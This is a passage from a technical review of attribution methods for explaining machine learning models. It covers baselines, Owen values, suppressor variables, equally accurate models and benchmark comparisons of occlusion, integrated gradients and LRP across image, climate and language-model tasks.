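
Averaging integrated gradients over several random-noise baselines, which requires no generative model, ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. This is strong evidence that the gains reported for generative paths came mostly from replacing the black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger also found that the published algorithm for Denoising Diffusion Path loses completeness because it averages gradients without multiplying them by the steps along the path, and that DiffIG trained the guidance for its paths with the same measure used to test it.

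The experiments show that, by these measures, following the data is not worth the extra effort. They do not show that unrealistic inputs are harmless. An image of random noise is far from any photograph, and deletion tests also run the classifier on altered images. A method might do well on such a test because it and the test use similar unrealistic inputs.

### Removing correlated features together

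The simplest way to handle redundancy is to remove correlated inputs as a group. Removing both smoke detectors lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair gets a score of 1. If the detectors always agree, the comparison uses only realistic inputs, (1, 1) and (0, 0). Removing inputs as a group also takes fewer queries than removing them separately. But the score doesn't show how much each member of the group contributed.

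The Owen value, another concept from cooperative game theory, divides the credit in two stages. It first divides the output among groups, as the Shapley value does with single features, and then divides each group's share among its members. For a feature i in a group G with m members, where there are K groups in total, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_T Σ_S [ 1 / (K · C(K − 1, |T|)) ] · [ 1 / (m · C(m − 1, |S|)) ] · [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S) ]

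Here T runs over all sets of groups other than G, with every member of each group included, and S runs over all sets of other members of G. |T| is the number of groups in T, and |S| is the number of features in S. As *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains, the members' scores add up to the Shapley value of the group as a whole.

Suppose a kitchen has two smoke detectors and the hall has one, and any of them can set off the alarm. If all three detect smoke, the Shapley value gives each ⅓, so the kitchen gets ⅔ only because it has more detectors. If we group the kitchen detectors, the Owen value gives the kitchen and the hall ½ each, and each kitchen detector gets ¼. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends this kind of attribution when several signals belong to the same source of evidence, and uses fraud detection as an example.

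Owen values also solve the duplicated-feature problem. For f = x₁ with conditional replacement, grouping x₂ with its copy gives x₁ a score of 0.55, the same as without the copy, and gives x₂ and its copy 0.225 each.

Owen values also take less computation, because the calculation splits at most one group at a time. With 16 features in four groups of four, exact Shapley values require the model's output for 65,536 sets of features, while Owen values require it for 464. This reduces the number of unrealistic combinations but doesn't eliminate them, because dividing the kitchen's share between its detectors still requires the output when one detects smoke and the other doesn't.

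The scores depend on the groups. Grouping one kitchen detector with the hall detector instead would give the other kitchen detector ½ and the two grouped detectors ¼ each. Knowledge of the features can guide the choice of groups for tables, but for images software has to decide which pixels belong together. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies Owen values to a tree of image regions that follows the picture's content instead of a fixed grid.

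In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) show that two common ways of dividing an image, rectangular blocks and clusters of similar pixels, can give inconsistent groups at different levels of detail. Their method starts from the edges in the image and builds groups whose small regions fit consistently into the large ones. On five image datasets and one tabular dataset, it produced more accurate attributions than other versions of SHAP and took less time.

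They also argue that ordinary Shapley values give almost no credit to pixels that are redundant within a region. The smoke detectors are a counterexample, since the Shapley value gives each of them ½ and only occlusion gives them zero. The stronger reason to use Owen values is that they prevent a region or a source of evidence from gaining credit just because it contains more features.

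## Suppressor variables and equally accurate models

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead about the data, even if it uses only realistic inputs. This can happen because a model may rely on a feature that has no connection with the target, or because many models may predict equally well while using the features differently.

### A feature that only removes noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a small example with two features. The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

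x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise. Since x₂ contains no trace of y, nobody can predict y from x₂ alone any better than by tossing a coin. But η₁ and η₂ are correlated, so x₂ reveals something about the noise in x₁.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out the best classifier for this problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. The classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁ and checks the sign of the result. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is 1.01x₂. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives

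f(x) = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

The subtraction lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable, and the best classifier gives it slightly more weight than it gives the only feature that carries information about y.

Haufe and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure, in which a disease affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Suppose a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A good model subtracts half the person's age from their blood pressure. Compared with a healthy 50-year-old, a 70-year-old with the disease gets a score of +30 for blood pressure and −10 for age. Someone reading these scores could wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

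### Why agreement between methods is not evidence

Suppose y is 1 and both noise terms are −0.8, so the input is (0.2, −0.8). The output is 0.71, which has the correct sign. Because the model is linear, occlusion, integrated gradients, LRP-0 and the marginal Shapley value with a zero baseline all give a score of 0.14 to the informative feature x₁ and four times as much, 0.57, to the suppressor x₂.

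These scores describe the model correctly, because the output would have been only 0.14 if x₂ had been zero. But the four methods' agreement is not evidence that x₂ is associated with y. They agree because they all multiply the same weights by the same inputs, and none uses the target.

Conditional replacement doesn't solve the problem either. If only x₂ is known, the expected output is zero, because the noise that x₂ predicts in x₁ cancels the model's correction. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ raises the expected output from 0.16 to 0.71. The Shapley value averages the two effects and gives x₂ a score of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for x₁.

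A deletion test would also confirm that x₂ is important, since setting it to zero in every example lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that tests of faithfulness can't show whether a highlighted feature is related to the target.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for methods that people use to learn about the data. A method has the statistical association property if a feature with a significant nonzero score always has a statistical association with the target:

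xⱼ gets a nonzero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The requirement works in one direction only, so a method may still give zero to a feature that is associated with the target. According to Haufe and colleagues, the following methods lack the property:

- the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition
- LIME, and SHAP with either marginal or conditional replacement
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
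- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would change the decision
- pixel flipping, a deletion test that can itself serve as an attribution method

For the Shapley value in general, the answer can depend on how one defines the value of a set of features.

The property is defined for one feature at a time, so it is too strict for pure interactions. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins show the same side. The coins together determine the target, but each coin alone is independent of it, so under a literal reading of the property, an attribution method could not give either coin a score.

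Some methods do give the suppressor exactly zero. Haufe and other colleagues proposed one of them, called Pattern, in 2014. For a linear model, it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over a dataset:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-feature example, this gives 0.91 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The calculation needs representative data but only query access to the model. Wilming and colleagues show that three other methods give x₂ zero: plots of the average output among examples that share a feature value, a measure of how much that average varies, and a version of the Shapley value based on each feature's correlation with the target. All of them use the correlations in the data.

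However, Pattern can misrepresent the model. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and an unused second input has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The inputs' covariances with the output are then 1 and 0.9, so Pattern would give nearly equal scores to an input the model uses and one it ignores.

### Testing the problem on images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built *XAI-TRIS*, a set of image benchmarks, to find out whether suppressors also mislead attribution methods on nonlinear problems. Each dataset contains 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels that show tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. There are four classification problems:

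- **Linear:** the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
- **Rigid:** a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

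The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the pixels around a shape reveal the noise underneath it and can act as suppressors.

Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and set the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%. They then applied 16 attribution methods, including LRP and integrated gradients. Their measures included the share of the total score that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to move the scores to match the shapes.

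Smoothed noise usually led to worse explanations than independent noise, most clearly on the rigid problem. No method was best overall. On the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image and ignores the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear problem but worse when the shapes moved.

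An edge filter can't explain a model, so its success shows that the benchmark measures how well a method finds the shapes, not how faithful it is to the model. If a network uses the surrounding pixels to cancel noise, a faithful method should highlight them, but the benchmark counts this as an error. The shapes' strength also varied between backgrounds. On the rigid problem, their weight in the image was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so suppressors may not explain the whole drop.

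### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's outputs around the input, as LIME and KernelSHAP do.
2. Take the training examples, give more weight to those close to the input, and compute the linear model's output ỹ = w·x for each.
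3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with this output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a small number that stabilises the result.

The PatternLocal paper illustrates its method with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁ and s₂ are signals and d is noise. The class depends on whether s₁s₂ is positive, and a model can compute this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the gradient of the product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. But the covariance of x₃ with ỹ is (1 − 2 + 1) times the variance of d, which is zero. PatternLocal's scores are therefore proportional to (1, 2, 0).

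Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any weighting that depends only on distance, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Giving nearby examples more weight changes these covariances. In the simpler model x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and s and d are normally distributed with variance 1, the suppressor x₂ still gets a tenth as much credit as x₁ if the weights follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 3, and half as much if the standard deviation is 1. A narrower curve fits a nonlinear model better but removes less of the suppressor.

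On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the XOR and rigid problems, except on the rigid problem with smoothed noise, where simple edge filters matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran an XOR test on 8 × 8 images, keeping the strength of the shapes constant while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is stronger evidence that correlated noise causes the errors, because the shapes did not become fainter.

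The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods on validation images with known correct answers, which users with real models don't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several methods had none.

They also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions, using a convolutional network that was more than 90% accurate. The table compares the full maps with maps that keep only scores above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). Lower numbers are better.

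| Method | Distance to lesions, full map | Distance, top scores | Share of score outside lesions, full map | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal beat LIME on all four measures but beat integrated gradients on only one. Its top scores were closer to the lesions on average, while integrated gradients placed a larger share of its top scores exactly on them, with very large variation between images. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the input, and the images must be aligned so that the same pixel represents roughly the same thing in each, which is usually true of brain scans but not of holiday photographs.

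### Is it wrong to report a suppressor?

One reply to this criticism is that the model uses the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) separates features that influence a model from features related to the target. In a linear model, the influential features are those with nonzero weights, so x₂ is one of them. If the sensor that measures x₂ failed and returned zero, the classifier's error rate would rise from 3% to 13%. An engineer who removed x₂ because Pattern scored it zero would cause the same increase.

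An attribution method used to audit a model should report any suppressor variable the model uses. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. But they object that a score doesn't explain why the model uses a feature, and many audits depend on the reason.

A hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex might be using it to predict job performance, or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. For example, women might score 5 points lower than equally capable men on a badly designed test. If the model adds 5 points for women, sex has a nonzero attribution, but the predictions are the same for equally capable men and women. Deleting sex from the model would bring back the test's bias.

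An auditor with data can tell these cases apart by also checking how the output varies with the attribute. If men and women in the data are equally capable on average, the corrected model gives both groups the same average prediction. The auditor needs the attribution to see that the model uses sex, and the comparison to see that this use cancels a difference between the groups.

In the blood pressure example, raising only the age entered into the model lowers the output. If the patient actually grows older, their normal blood pressure rises too, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues warn against using attributions or counterfactual explanations to choose treatments, because changing a suppressor can change the prediction without affecting the disease.

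### Models that predict the same and explain differently

The suppressor example has a single best linear classifier, up to scale, but when inputs are strongly correlated, many models can be almost equally good. Suppose again that two inputs are always identical. The models x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ then make the same predictions on all the data, but their attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (2, −1). We cannot tell from data of this kind, however much we have, which model matches the process that produced the target.

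The random starting weights can determine which of the equally accurate models training produces. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the weights never changes. If the correct total is 1, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final weights. Someone who trains the model twice can therefore get opposite rankings of the two inputs.

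A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform almost equally well but use the inputs differently. If the inputs are only nearly identical, the models in the set make slightly different predictions and can be told apart with enough data. For inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the predictions x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A difference this small can easily go undetected in a small or noisy dataset.

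### Retraining networks on synthetic sea temperatures

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested whether correlated inputs make attribution methods less faithful or make the trained networks differ from one another. To do this, they needed data for which they knew the true attributions.

They started with maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies (deviations from normal temperature) on a grid of 18 × 32 cells, of which 460 remained after they removed the land. They generated synthetic maps with the same correlations as the real ones, including links between distant regions. They then strengthened the correlations in steps by mixing in a matrix in which every pair of cells has a correlation of 1. This gave nine levels of correlation.

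The target was the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so each cell's true attribution was the value of its function. Each function consisted of straight segments with different slopes, which made the problem nonlinear without introducing interactions between cells.

For each level of correlation, Krell and colleagues created training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. They trained ten networks on each set, 360 in total. All the networks had six hidden layers, and those trained on the same set differed only in their random starting weights. For each network, they computed attributions for 100 training maps and 100 validation maps, then measured how strongly these correlated with the true attributions and with those from the other networks.

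They compared three methods: the gradient, gradient times input, and KernelSHAP with 10,000 model evaluations per map. With 5,000 evaluations or fewer, KernelSHAP's scores varied between runs. They included the gradient only as a check, and it matched the true attributions much less closely than the other two did.

Krell and colleagues left out integrated gradients, occlusion and a basic form of LRP because Mamalakis and colleagues had found in an earlier benchmark that these methods gave results identical or nearly identical to those of gradient times input. In that benchmark, LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 failed because it could not show the sign of a contribution. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME, but its scores had almost no correlation with the true attributions.

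### Stronger correlation widened the spread

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the true attributions. The average rose at first, probably because stronger correlations made the maps simpler and the target easier to predict. But agreement also varied more as correlation increased, with a sharp jump in variation at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. At high correlation, many attributions were very close to the true ones, while others were further from them than any at low correlation.

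More data reduced the problem. With a million maps, the attributions closely matched the true ones at every level of correlation. Accurate attributions are therefore possible even when correlation is strong, but most climate researchers have far fewer than a million independent examples. A century of monthly records, for instance, provides only 1,200 maps.

Krell and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to differences between the networks. In one of their faithfulness tests, they set 50 random cells to zero and checked whether the change in output matched those cells' total score. The results hardly changed as correlation increased, so the attributions still described each network about as well, but the networks had learned different functions. The scores were also distributed over more cells at higher correlation, even with large training sets.

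This conclusion may not apply to models with strong interactions. When a model is a sum of separate functions, removing a cell has the same effect whatever the other cells contain, so unrealistic combinations of cells cause little error. The networks learned to approximate such a function, so they were unlikely to show the failures that occur when inputs can replace each other, as with the two smoke detectors. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the form of the function, and they plan to test convolutional networks.

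### Disagreement between networks as a warning sign

In practice, nobody knows the true attributions, but researchers can train several networks and compare their explanations. Krell and colleagues found that the more closely the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed with one another, the more closely they matched the truth, in a roughly linear relationship. They suggest using disagreement as a sign that correlated inputs may be affecting the results.

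This check is useful to anyone who has the training data and the resources to repeat the training, but a customer who can only query a finished model can't run it. Krell and colleagues also say the relationship needs testing on other datasets and types of network before anyone relies on it.

Disagreement between networks' attributions is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of their reliability, because networks trained in the same way can share the same preference. For example, a penalty on the squares of the weights favours an even split between identical inputs, so every network would give (½, ½) even if only x₁ affected the target. Retraining doesn't reveal suppressors either. With enough data, every good linear classifier in the two-feature example has weights close to 0.70 and −0.71 after scaling, and gives x₂ a high score.

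### Scoring blocks of cells

The value for each input differs among the three models of identical inputs, but the total for the pair is always 1. Krell and colleagues tested whether the same idea works on their grids by scoring square blocks of cells, from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8. They used four of the ten networks because KernelSHAP takes so much computation.

Summing scores over 2 × 2 blocks, instead of comparing single cells, substantially increased the agreement with the true attributions. The networks had mostly differed in how they divided credit among neighbouring cells. Summing also evens out other errors, so some improvement would be likely even without correlation. But the gain tended to be larger in more strongly correlated datasets, which suggests that correlation was a major cause of the disagreement.

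They calculated the block scores in two ways, by applying KernelSHAP to whole blocks and by adding up the scores of single cells. The results were almost identical, so someone who already has cell scores can add them up to get block scores without querying the model again. This may not work for models with interactions. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and other colleagues found that explanations at different scales could describe the model's behaviour in opposite ways.

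Square blocks also can't combine distant inputs. Sea temperatures in distant regions can rise and fall together, so two networks may make the same prediction from different regions. Larger blocks remove the disagreement between the networks' maps only if they cover both regions, and then the maps no longer show which region each network used.

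## Measured comparisons of the three families

Samek and colleagues made an early comparison of all three families in a 2021 journal review. They used occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP to explain the predictions of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and measured how faithful, readable and fast each method was. Several of them had helped develop LRP, and they describe their point of view as slightly biased.

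### Pixel-flipping on two image classifiers

They measured faithfulness with pixel-flipping, a deletion test that records the class score after each removal.

The faster the score falls as the method's highest-ranked pixels are removed, the more the network depends on those pixels. Samek and colleagues filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts.

Removing the pixels picked out by any of the three methods lowered the class score much faster than removing pixels at random. With integrated gradients, the score fell fastest at first but then levelled off. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels took away most of the class score, although the dog still looked almost intact. The altered photograph was now an adversarial example, an image whose content clearly does not match the network's output. Integrated gradients had found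 the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that made up the dog. With occlusion and LRP, removing pixels steadily reduced the evidence for the class until none was left.

LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps with pooling layers, while ResNet-50 uses convolutions that skip positions. Samek and colleagues think pooling makes it easier to pass relevance back. Their explanation is plausible, but the two networks also differ in depth and in how their layers connect, so this comparison can't show whether pooling caused the difference.

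The comparison also used the file size of the compressed heatmap as a measure of readability. On VGG-16, the average was about 700 bytes for occlusion, 1,800 for LRP and 5,800 for integrated gradients. File size measures simplicity, not usefulness, since a blank map would have the smallest file.

### Speed depends on the settings

The speeds are in explanations per second, on a graphics processor that handled up to 16 images at a time:

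| Method | Settings | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 32-pixel patches, stride of 16 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 steps from each of 5 random starting points | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | one backward pass | 204.1 | 188.7 |

On VGG-16, LRP was 35 times as fast as integrated gradients and 85 times as fast as occlusion. Most of the difference comes from the number of passes through the network. For each image, occlusion needed 169 altered copies and integrated gradients needed 25 gradients. If the time per pass stays the same, integrated gradients with 300 steps would take about 2 seconds per explanation, and occlusion with a stride of 8 would take about 1.5 seconds.

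The order can change when a model has few features. With eight inputs, occlusion needs only nine queries, which is fewer passes than the 25 gradients in this test.

### Pixel-flipping is a series of occlusions

If pixel-flipping and occlusion use the same replacement value, the first step of pixel-flipping lowers the output by exactly the removed pixel's occlusion score. The pixel with the highest occlusion score is therefore always the best one to remove first. The rest of the ranking may be poor, because occlusion scores don't measure the effect of removing several pixels together.

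For example, add a third sensor to the two smoke detectors that can replace each other:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.4. With a zero baseline, the two methods remove the inputs in different orders:

| Method | Scores | Order of removal | Output after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0, 0.4) | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |

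Occlusion wins if the test stops after one removal, and integrated gradients wins if it continues to the end.

Pixel-flipping, like occlusion, has trouble with correlated features. If the two detectors always agree, removing one produces an input that never occurs. Inpainting makes the altered images more realistic, but it can restore a removed pixel to nearly its old value and so hide the network's reliance on it. Designing the test involves the same choice between marginal and conditional replacement as designing an attribution method, and a method that uses the same kind of replacement as the test has an advantage.

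Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, ran pixel-flipping on 100 images each for VGG-16 and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They stopped after removing 5% of the pixels. Lower scores are better:

| Method | VGG-16 | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ, best γ | 4.81 | 3.53 |
| SmoothGrad, best noise level | 4.81 | 5.10 |
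| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 5.03 | 4.58 |
| Shapley values, 25 rounds of removal | not tested | 3.49 |

The comparison favours LRP and SmoothGrad, because their figures are the best of several settings, while integrated gradients had only one setting.

They also checked whether a method gives different maps for different classes. To do this, they put the attributions for every class into a matrix, with one column per class, and scaled each column to sum to 1. From the matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, they computed

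√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

If all classes have the same map, only σ₁ is above zero and the result is 1. With two classes and two pixels, if each class's relevance is all on a different pixel, the result is √2, or about 1.41. This measure doesn't test faithfulness, because assigning each class a different random pixel would also score well.

For LRP on VGG-16, this measure was best at γ = 0.04, but the pixel-flipping score was best at γ = 0.3. The heatmaps at γ = 0.3 had little noise but differed little between classes.

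### Photographs that cannot affect the output

Researchers can test an attribution without removing any inputs if they know which ones the model can't use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built such a test, DiFull, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final layers. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three.

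The score was the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. Attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25, and a perfect score is 1. The photographs in the top-left and bottom-right corners showed the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

Integrated gradients was nearly perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion and LRP also did well, occlusion because covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late layer, highlighted both photographs of the class. RISE did poorly with 1,000 masks, because it assigns importance even to pixels that have no effect.

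LRP's good result depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues show that under some rules, rewriting a network can give high relevance to pixels that have no influence on the output. A small example shows how. For inputs that are not negative, the function f = x₁ can be written as

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

At (1, 3), the hidden neurons have activations of 4 and 3, and the output is 1. If only positive contributions count, the neuron for the sum gets all the relevance and passes 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the output. LRP-0 gives the correct scores, 1 and 0.

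A method that fails DiFull has made a definite mistake, but passing is weaker evidence because random scores confined to the correct photograph would also pass. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also used an older test, the Grid Pointing Game, in which the whole grid passes through an ordinary network. At the pixel level, integrated gradients placed positive scores outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it, while LRP did well. Scores outside the correct photograph aren't always errors in this test, because if the grid contains two dogs of different breeds, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other.

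Grad-CAM seemed much better than integrated gradients in such tests, but people usually apply the two at different depths. Grad-CAM explains only the last layers, while integrated gradients explains the whole network, which is harder. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer, the two methods located the correct photograph about equally well. Occlusion also improved when applied to deeper layers. However, an explanation from the last layer leaves out most of the network.

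Much of the weak result at pixel level came from noise. On the image network VGG19, integrated gradients located the photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer after its map was blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide. The images were 448 pixels wide, so the blurred map located objects but not details.

LRP did well at every depth, but only with some rules. At pixel level, it located the photographs poorly with γ at 0.01 or less, but well with the common value of 0.25 or when only positive contributions counted. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the scores. If negative contributions play little part as relevance passes back through the network, a region with positive relevance in the last layer keeps it all the way to the pixels. The map then looks good mainly because the last layer had already located the object, and it omits the negative contributions from the layers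 in between.

### Recognising the decade from a temperature map

Positive contributions alone are less suitable for climate data, where cooling in one region can be as informative as warming in another. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to recognise the decade of a simulated map of global temperatures. They tested integrated gradients, several LRP rules, a method based on Shapley values and several gradient methods, but not occlusion. They measured five properties:

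- **Robustness:** small changes to the map change the explanation only a little.
- **Faithfulness:** changing highly ranked cells changes the prediction.
- **Complexity:** a few cells have most of the attribution.
- **Localisation:** high scores fall in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic.
- **Randomisation:** the explanation changes when one alters the network's weights or explains another class.

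Each result was converted to a skill score, where 0 is no better than a random map and 1 is perfect. On the fully connected network, all the methods scored similarly for robustness, between 0.85 and 0.93. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP-0 were the most faithful, with scores of up to 0.6. LRP-αβ with only positive contributions reached at most 0.42 and scored worst on randomisation. On the convolutional network, a mixture of LRP rules adapted to the type of layer was the most robust but less faithful than the simpler LRP-0.

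Some rankings reversed between the fully connected and convolutional networks, even though the two had similar accuracy. LRP-αβ had the best localisation score on the fully connected network and the second worst on the convolutional one. All the localisation scores were low, possibly because the networks relied on other regions. The faithfulness tests share the weakness of pixel-flipping because they replaced many cells in maps where neighbouring cells have similar temperatures.

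### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided replacing inputs by using the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection whose equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly. The equations give the exact derivatives of the true forecast. They put these derivatives into the formulas of the attribution methods and obtained three references: the derivative itself, the derivative times the input, and the derivative averaged along a path from the mean state.

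The methods fell into three groups: the plain gradient; gradient times input and LRP; and integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. Except for LRP-αβ, the sizes of a method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with its own reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different kind of method. A benchmark with a single "true" attribution may therefore mostly show which methods measure the same thing as the benchmark.

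The choice of LRP rule mattered even in this small network. LRP-ε and LRP-γ each had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, but LRP-αβ with only positive contributions had a correlation of 0.68. Higgs and colleagues applied the γ and αβ rules in just one layer.

The references describe the physical system, and the network may have learned something different. Agreement with the physics was best in the unstable region, where small changes can greatly alter the system's course, even though the network's forecasts were worse there. In calmer regions, a network can forecast well with many different incorrect derivatives. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that an attribution describes the physics.

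Robustness is also a questionable goal for explanations of chaotic systems. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the input should change the forecast, so a stable explanation may be wrong there. Higgs and colleagues also object to faithfulness tests that change one physical variable without changing related ones, and suggest changing coherent groups of variables together.

An experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. A network estimated the average global temperature in 2022 from a temperature map. With a baseline of 0°C, the attributions highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850–1880 as the baseline, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. The first map explains the estimate relative to 0°C and the second relative to the 1850–1880 climate, so a test that ranks one above the other has to assume which comparison the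 user wants.

### Finding the subject of a verb

For language models, grammar can indicate which word an attribution method should score highly. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

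They compared two versions of LRP with ALTI-Logit, which also divides up the logit but doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. The "LRP" row treats attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP does not. Higher scores are better:

| Method | BERT-large | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.560 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
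| Size of the gradient | 0.555 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was the best method on Llama but the weakest of the three decomposition methods on GPT-2. The smaller models in both families showed a similar pattern. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, because the two families have similar components. On the smaller BERT model, gradient size tied with AttnLRP at 0.775, so AttnLRP's advantage over simple gradients also depends on the model.

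The choice of measure also mattered. When they tested whether only the subject's tokens had positive scores, every method did worse than random scores or only slightly better, so they concluded that the measure was unsuitable. Errors in the expected answers can be just as damaging. An earlier benchmark had marked the wrong subject in some sentences, and ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on it with GPT2-small, compared with 0.81 on the corrected data.

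Even when the grammatical subject is marked correctly, a model might choose the verb based on another plural word in the sentence. A faithful attribution would then highlight that word and be counted as wrong.

Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients and occlusion-style methods because they take more computation. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, which users can't tune without a known answer. This is a fair practical objection, but leaving these methods out means the test can't rank the three families.

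### Larger language models

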